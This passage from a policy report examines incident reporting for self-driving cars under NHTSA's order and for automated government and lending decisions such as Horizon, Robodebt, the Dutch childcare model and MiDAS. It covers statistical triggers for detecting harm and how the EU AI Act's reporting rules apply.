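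It would help if the reporting form required companies to describe what the vehicle did from the first impact until it came to rest, and to attach the recording. Cruise's omission came to light fairly quickly because the car had filmed everything and officials could demand the footage. The current order requires companies to update a report when they learn something materially new, but Cruise already had the information it left out.

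### Why the number of crashes is not a ranking

The first figures NHTSA published, in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems, including 273 by Tesla and 90 by Honda, and 130 crashes with automated driving systems, including 62 by Waymo. The figures could not show whether Tesla's and Waymo's systems were the most dangerous, although those companies reported the most crashes in their categories.

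One reason is that NHTSA did not have comparable figures for how far each company's vehicles had driven with the system engaged. Another is that companies differ in how they learn of crashes, and those that detect crashes better will report more of them. Many Teslas send data about a crash to the manufacturer automatically, whereas a company without such a connection may hear about one only if a customer complains or sues. Waymo owns its cars and can inspect them for even minor damage.

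The counts are also a poor measure of fault. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a March 2026 report in which a Waymo car in Los Angeles started moving when a traffic light turned green, and an SUV hit it from behind. This counts as one Waymo crash, just as it would if the Waymo had hit the SUV.

Even the total is uncertain, because several companies may report the same crash and each may file more than one version. NHTSA warns on its data page that companies also sometimes confused automated driving systems with Level 2 systems. NHTSA had found 367 reports when it closed its first Waymo investigation, but only 109 involved crashes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

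Public records of individual cases often lack the most useful details. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the written description. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions limit what the public can learn even about fatal crashes. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether crashes became rarer after an update.

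### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates. Most of the main studies come from Waymo itself.

| Study | Miles without a driver | Result compared with human drivers | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 85% fewer crashes with a reported injury | Waymo |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims | Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re |
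| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury | Waymo |

In the first study, Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 20. The company has since claimed 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious ones, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

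Waymo has an interest in these results, but it has to report the crashes they are based on to NHTSA, so it can't easily hide them. The human crash rate is less certain, because police never hear about many minor crashes and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Kusano and colleagues raised the human rate to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that go unrecorded. Without that adjustment, the 85% reduction would be about 78%, which is still large.

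Critics also object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic brakes. Di Lillo and colleagues tested part of this objection by comparing Waymo with human drivers in recent models, and still found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. A weakness of this measure is that injury claims can take years to settle, and both injury claims against Waymo were still open.

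There is less evidence on the worst crashes. The 2025 study had so few serious injuries that the plausible range for their reduction ran from 39% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. All three studies cover far fewer miles.

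The results also apply only to Waymo and the cities and roads where it was driving. Overall, they are strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people there than human drivers do. They do not make the school bus fault acceptable, because a system can be safer on average and still have a dangerous flaw that a software update could remove.

### The trouble with counting takeovers

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how many miles they had driven and how often a test driver had taken over because the technology failed or safety required it. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per takeover, or "disengagement", which gave the public a way to compare robotaxis before most of them drove without a test driver.

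Ranking companies by miles per disengagement produced some strange results. The Chinese company Baidu reported about 205 miles per disengagement in 2018 and 18,050 in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo's 13,219. Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles in California that year and reported six disengagements, so a few different decisions about what to count would have changed its position.

Companies could leave out takeovers that they did not consider necessary for safety, and they chose where to test. A company that tested on empty suburban roads could therefore score better than one with better cars that tested in central San Francisco. Kyle Vogt, then at Cruise, made this point in a 2020 essay, *The Disengagement Myth*. Waymo also said publicly that the figures gave no useful insight into its technology. Both companies were right, although they had an interest in discrediting a ranking they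 had just lost.

Counting takeovers could make testing more dangerous. A careful test driver takes over early, before anyone can tell whether the car would have driven safely without help. If every takeover counts against the company, it has a reason to tell its drivers to wait. A car with nobody in it can't have this kind of takeover, so the measure became less relevant as the technology improved.

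Crash rates have largely replaced disengagement rates for comparing safety. In 2025, California's DMV also proposed replacing the annual disengagement reports with more frequent reports on specific problems, such as system failures, hard braking and cars that stop in the road and can't move. These events are easier to define than a necessary takeover, though a company could still reduce its count by choosing easier roads.

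### Why the scheme works

NHTSA's order works mainly because other people can see crashes. There is usually another driver or a police officer who can contradict a company that stays silent, or a damaged object that is evidence of the crash. An air bag deployment, like the events that aviation rules list, needs no interpretation before a company reports it.

The order is much weaker when there is no collision. A school district, journalists and bus cameras had to reveal the school bus problem. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said there was also a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may do serious harm without touching anything. NHTSA could add such events to the order, since a blocked fire engine is about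 as easy to recognise as a crash.

Recorded data lets officials check what a company tells them. Waymo could trace the school bus fault to a particular software release because it knew which version each car was running. The recordings are most useful when someone outside the company also has a copy, as the Austin school district did.

A car also has a licence plate and a known manufacturer, so even a passer-by can identify who should explain its behaviour. Waymo both built the driving system and ran the cars, so it could not pass responsibility to a customer. Holding the manufacturer responsible is harder with Level 2 systems, because it can blame the human driver and may not hear about the crash.

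NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses to fix a safety defect, but it rarely needs to, since companies usually file one themselves once an investigation is under way. Under the recall query, Waymo may have to do more if its first repair is inadequate. The government is also using what it has learned to write general rules. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), officials are developing requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, which would apply to every company.

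## Automated decisions about people

Bystanders, police officers and bus cameras can reveal what a robotaxi did, but there is no crash to see when software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, a loan or a job. The refusal letter looks the same as a correct one, and the recipient knows only about their own case. Someone the police stop because of a false facial-recognition match may never learn that software was involved.

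Some harm can be seen only by comparing groups. Suppose a bank's software refuses 100 of every 1,000 qualified applicants in the north of a city, and 200 of every 1,000 equally qualified applicants in the south. About half the refusals in the south would not have happened in the north, but nobody can tell which half. Any applicant refused in the south could reasonably conclude that they had just been unlucky.

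An accident report usually starts with someone who knows that something has gone wrong. With automated decisions about people, an authority may have to combine many cases before anyone can tell. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports help people discover a harm, but nobody can act on them until someone aggregates them.

### Four public failures

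Official inquiries and reviews have documented four large failures of this kind. Only the Dutch one involved a model that had learned from data. The other systems followed rules that people had written.

| System | Kind of software | What went wrong | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, United Kingdom | Conventional accounting software | Bugs created false shortfalls in post office accounts | About 10,000 people eligible for compensation by mid-2025 |
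| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed formula | Averaging created false welfare debts | A$1.76 billion claimed from about 433,000 people |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Learned risk model, with officials making the decisions | The model used nationality, and officials demanded full repayment for small errors | Tens of thousands of parents |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules | Mismatched records and unanswered questions became findings of fraud | 40,195 automatic findings, about 85% of them wrong |

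The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew that it could show losses that had not happened, as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found in the first volume of its report. The postmasters who ran the branches began to complain almost at once. The Post Office insisted that the data were accurate, held postmasters liable for the shortfalls and, until 2013, prosecuted some of them for theft or fraud. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people.

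Postmasters had trouble finding out about one another's cases. According to Computer Weekly's *IT worker evidence reveals a toxic Post Office IT helpdesk*, the magazine investigated seven postmasters' cases in 2009, and the Post Office had told each of them that nobody else was having problems. Yet it had written to one postmaster, Alan Bates, that it needed a consistent approach for "all such cases". In a 2019 judgment quoted in a document from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the judge said this could only sensibly mean there were other cases. By then, Bates and about 555 other claimants had jointly sued the Post Office.

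A reporting duty would probably have exposed Horizon's faults years earlier if it had covered both Fujitsu, which knew about the bugs, and the postmasters, who knew about the shortfalls. Even if Fujitsu had stayed silent, an independent authority could have noticed many branches reporting the same unexplained losses. According to a Post Office board paper, the judge criticised the Post Office and Fujitsu for being too quick to assume that postmasters were at fault. This is a good reason not to send such complaints to the company alone. A fuller account of who knew what is still to come. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the inquiry's other five volumes were some months away.

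Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income in tax records. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other half. The tax record showed A$26,000. Robodebt spread this evenly over 26 fortnights, so the person seemed to have concealed A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. Unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before, the agency claimed they owed it money.

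The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted the legality of using average income to establish welfare debts in 2014, before the scheme began. From March 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people with similar debts could not easily learn of them.

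Ordinary incident reports would have added little in Australia, because officials already had the legal advice, and by January 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints. It would have been more useful to require the agency to tell an independent body whenever a tribunal rejected its method, and to publish its response.

The Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to choose which applications officials should check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had discriminated by using whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, which no parent could have discovered from their own letter.

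Other parts of the scandal were visible much sooner. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority advised it to compensate one group of parents, and the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of them. A duty to compare how often the model selected people of different nationalities might have exposed the discrimination. It would have done less to stop the harsh repayments, which were official policy and which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019.

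Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the software sent the claimant questions, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency later reviewed the findings and found that about 85% of the fully automated ones were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff.

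The agency could have discovered this without complaints or access to the software's code. If staff had picked 100 automatic findings at random in the first month and investigated them properly, they would probably have found about 85 mistakes.

### Testing complaints as they arrive

An authority that receives complaints from the public can look for patterns while they are still coming in. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test of whether any group of users files more than its share of the reports about a system. For each group, the authority starts by assuming that

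μ ≤ β × μ₀

where μ is the group's share of reports, μ₀ is its share of everyone who used the system, and β is the degree of over-representation the authority will tolerate. It raises an alarm when the reports make this assumption untenable. Unlike the disproportionality analysis that drug regulators use to compare products, this test compares different users of one product, so the authority has to know who the users are.

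Checking after every report creates more chances for a false alarm. One version of the test solves this by tracking an imaginary bet that the group is over-represented. The bet starts with one dollar, which grows with each report from the group and shrinks with each report from anyone else. If the group's true share is within the limit, the bet is at best fair, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $200 is at most 1 in 200, however often the authority checks.

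Suppose people over 55 make up 10% of a lender's applicants, and the authority sets β at 1.5. The test then asks whether they file more than 15% of the complaints. With the stake fixed at the maximum that the method allows, the sums are simple:

- A complaint from someone over 55 multiplies the money by 1 + (1 − 0.15) = 1.85.
- A complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

If the authority watches ten groups and accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, the money has to reach 10/0.05 = $200. The following example assumes that 30% of the complaints come from people over 55.

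| Complaints so far | From people over 55 | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | $4 |
| 40 | 12 | $17 |
| 60 | 18 | $70 |
| 80 | 24 | $288 |

The authority would have its alarm by the 80th complaint. If only 12 of the 80 had come from people over 55, the dollar would have shrunk to about three cents. (The full method adjusts the stake as reports arrive instead of starting at the maximum, so it could need slightly more complaints here.)

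An alarm shows that a group complains more than its share, which is not the same as being harmed more. Dai and colleagues therefore need an assumption about reporting behaviour. They compare the number of reports with the number of harmful events, both within the group and among all users. If the group's ratio is at most *b* times the overall ratio, then

the group's rate of harm ÷ the average rate of harm ≥ β/*b*

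In the example, if people over 55 file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmful event as users in general, their rate of harm is at least 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 times the average. If that ratio, *b*, could be as high as 1.5, the alarm no longer shows that the lender treats them worse than average.

The opposite error, missing a real disparity, may matter more for people who distrust officials or struggle with forms. If a group is harmed at twice the average rate but is half as likely to report it, the group will file its expected share of complaints and the test will miss the disparity. An authority cannot tell from the complaints alone whether this is happening.

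### Vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues tried the method on the US vaccine safety database's reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They set β at 2, assuming that no group would file mistaken reports at more than twice the overall reporting rate. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Both groups do have a higher risk of myocarditis after vaccination.

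That is impressively few reports, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They also had to multiply separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many people in each group had received a vaccine.

The mortgage test was harder. It used real 2019 applications from about 183,000 people to three of the largest US lenders, with applicants divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Harm meant refusing a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated them under different assumptions about who would complain. These are the average results of the betting test over 100 runs.

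| Who complains most readily | Reports until an alarm, β = 1.2 | True risk of the flagged group, compared with average | Reports until an alarm, β = 1.8 | True risk of the flagged group, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times | 16,425 | 1.98 times |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 times | 9,977 | 1.89 times |
| Refused applicants with the weakest finances | 403 | 1.65 times | 4,629 | 1.76 times |

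The betting test flagged groups that did have a higher risk, even when the people with the weakest case complained most. A quicker, approximate version was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and the same misleading complaints, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups' risk was only 1.05 times the average.

A stricter limit also requires far more data, so Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it. A national lender may receive several hundred complaints, but a small employer's hiring software might never attract that many. The mortgage result is also weakened by the lack of credit scores in the public data. A healthy debt ratio doesn't prove that an applicant qualified for the loan, so a flagged group is a reason to examine the lender's files, not proof of discrimination.

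### Why appeals give a distorted picture

A law could instead require a report when a measurable result crosses a set threshold. The share of decisions that tribunals overturn is an obvious candidate, since public agencies usually have this figure already. But people who appeal are not a random sample of the people the software refused.

Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 claims, and the tribunal that hears the appeals always decides correctly. Agency A explains its decisions well, so people with a good case are much more likely to appeal than people without one. Agency B sends letters that nobody understands, and only 2% of people appeal, whether or not they have a good case.

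| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 (10%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 200 | 60 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 180 | 140 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 200/380 = 53% | 60/200 = 30% |

If agencies had to report whenever more than 40% of appeals succeeded, only Agency A would report, although Agency B makes three times as many mistakes. Agency B also has fewer appeals, so every figure an outsider can see makes it look better.

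Re-examining a random sample of decisions avoids this problem. If independent staff investigated 200 refusals from each agency, they would expect to find about 20 mistakes at Agency A and 60 at Agency B. Allowing for chance, the plausible error rates for refusals would be about 6–14% at Agency A and 24–36% at Agency B, ranges that do not overlap. The sample can be this small even if an agency makes millions of decisions. The staff should not see the software's answer first, because they may just agree with it.

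People who recheck automated decisions have to apply the law rather than the agency's own method. Rechecking a Robodebt debt by averaging the same income again would have found no error. In the Dutch childcare benefit cases, even checking the repayment demands against the law as courts then understood it would have confirmed many of them.

Appeals are still worth counting, because counting them takes the authority almost no extra work and an appeal can show that a whole method is unlawful. The count should include cases that an agency drops before a ruling. In 2019 the Australian government cancelled the debt of Madeleine Masterton, who had brought a test case against Robodebt, so the court never ruled in her case on whether the scheme was lawful.

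### Gaps between groups and sudden changes

A group-based trigger could require a report when refusal rates differ between groups by more than a set amount. American hiring guidelines adopted a simple version of this comparison, the four-fifths rule, in 1978. If an employer hired 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants, the women's rate was 70% of the men's. A ratio under 80% generally counted as evidence of an adverse effect, which the employer then had to justify.

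Comparing the share of refusals that were mistaken in each group is a better test of fairness than comparing overall refusal rates. Overall rates may differ because one group contains more people who don't qualify, and the software may be unfair even if they are equal. But comparing mistaken refusals requires more re-examination. An authority would need to re-examine about 680 refusals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15%. Small minorities may have too few cases for this, so the authority might need to combine data from several years or several users of the same software.

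The agency or company also has to know which group each person belongs to. European companies have often worried that collecting data on ethnicity or health to check for bias would break privacy law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU's 2026 amendments let developers and deployers of any AI system use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though the amendments don't require anyone to check for it.

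Sudden changes are easier to detect because doing so requires only a count of decisions. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a week and normally refuses 20%. Chance alone would rarely push refusals above 238 (200 plus three standard deviations of about 12.6), so a higher number would require an explanation. Refusals also vary with the season and the economy, so the limit would have to allow for that.

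This trigger might have worked well in Australia, where the welfare agency went from about 20,000 income reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week in 2016. Unexplained shortfalls also rose suddenly after Horizon arrived, according to Computer Weekly. Both changes came when a new system replaced an older process, so the comparison has to include the period before the launch, because software that has been wrong since its first day will otherwise look stable.

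### What the EU's rules would catch

The EU's AI Act is the main AI law that makes wrongful decisions reportable, because its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. The American state laws on frontier AI would miss almost all such decisions, because they apply only above a threshold of computing power, and software that sorts benefit claims needs a tiny fraction of that. Matias and Zhang, writing about New York's law, argue for criteria based on a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and where people deploy it.

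The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the fundamental-rights ground narrowly. An infringement is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights "on a large scale". The Commission worries that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. Its examples of reportable cases include:

- recruitment software that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender
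- credit scoring that excludes people with names from a certain region or who live in certain neighbourhoods
- a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

These examples cover the right kinds of harm, but they describe faults that someone has already identified. A rejected candidate can't tell that the software excluded a whole group. The employer may not know either, and the developer, who has the main duty to report, may never see the applications. Under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident should inform the developer within 24 hours. The draft does not specify how many people count as a "large scale", or how large a gap between groups must be to count.

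The draft also gives an example of indirect harm in which one person loses a loan because credit software wrongly flags them. Given the requirement of large scale, this case would apparently not be reportable by itself. That is defensible if someone adds up the individual cases, but the draft does not require anyone to do so. Article 85 of the Act lets people complain directly to an authority, which could apply a test like the one by Dai and colleagues to the complaints.

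If that test flags a hiring tool, the developer could reply that a statistical gap does not by itself prove an infringement, because EU law allows some unequal effects if they are a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. A court may take years to decide whether a given effect qualifies. The Act requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, but the developer can still dispute whether the result is unlawful. A numerical trigger would avoid that dispute by requiring a report of the gap itself and leaving the legal question for later.

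In some industries, the AI Act adds only a duty to report infringements of fundamental rights. This is the case for banks that already have to report technical failures under an equivalent EU law. The European Commission gives the example of a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. If authorities interpret this duty too narrowly, the Act will add almost no reporting requirements for these banks.

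The Act would probably not have covered three of the four scandals, Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS. It applies to software that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Only the Dutch risk model clearly resembles the systems that the Act's drafters had in mind. A government that wants to detect failures like Robodebt should base the reporting duty on the decision and its effect on people, whatever kind of software makes the decision.

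The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, so even machine-learning models may not have to comply for years. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in summer 2026 that the Commission had also not published its final guidance and that several countries had not yet appointed the responsible authorities. According to the AI governance company Modulos, the rules don't apply to systems already in use unless their design changes significantly, but systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

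### Explanation or outcome evidence

Some critics think that reporting is the wrong remedy, and that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions like these. The European Commission shares part of their concern, saying on its *AI Act* page that if nobody can find out why a system made a decision, it may be hard to tell whether it treated a job applicant or benefit claimant unfairly. Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use models people can understand, because these are often about as accurate as opaque ones, and explanations added to an opaque model afterwards can be wrong. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the government had disclosed too little for anyone to check it.

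A model's inputs alone can reveal some faults. A list of the Dutch model's inputs would have shown that it used nationality. But removing nationality might not have solved the problem, since other inputs, such as postcode, can stand in for it. Finding that kind of discrimination still requires comparing the model's results between groups.

Robodebt is the best evidence that explaining how a system makes decisions is not enough to stop its errors. Its formula fits in one sentence and anyone could have checked the arithmetic, yet the scheme lasted more than four years. Horizon's code was also readable in principle. Evidence about outcomes, such as how many debts or shortfalls independent investigators found to be false, would have helped in both cases.

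Outcome evidence works best when an investigator can establish the right answer. Payslips can show whether someone earned A$1,000 in a given fortnight, even if the software is completely opaque. But a lender that rejects an applicant never finds out whether its prediction about repayment was right. It could approve a few of the applicants it would normally refuse, chosen at random, and see how many repay, but that costs money, and an employer can hardly hire people at random. The argument for readable models is therefore much stronger for predictions than for decisions that depend on checkable facts.

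Outcome evidence also arrives only after the system has harmed people, and it doesn't show whether a particular person's refusal was a mistake. To judge that, the person needs to know which facts and which rule the agency relied on, but not how the model works. Someone accused under Robodebt could have spotted the error from a letter stating that the agency had assumed equal earnings in every fortnight. If an agency can't give even that much of a reason because its model doesn't provide one, it should not let the model make the final decision.
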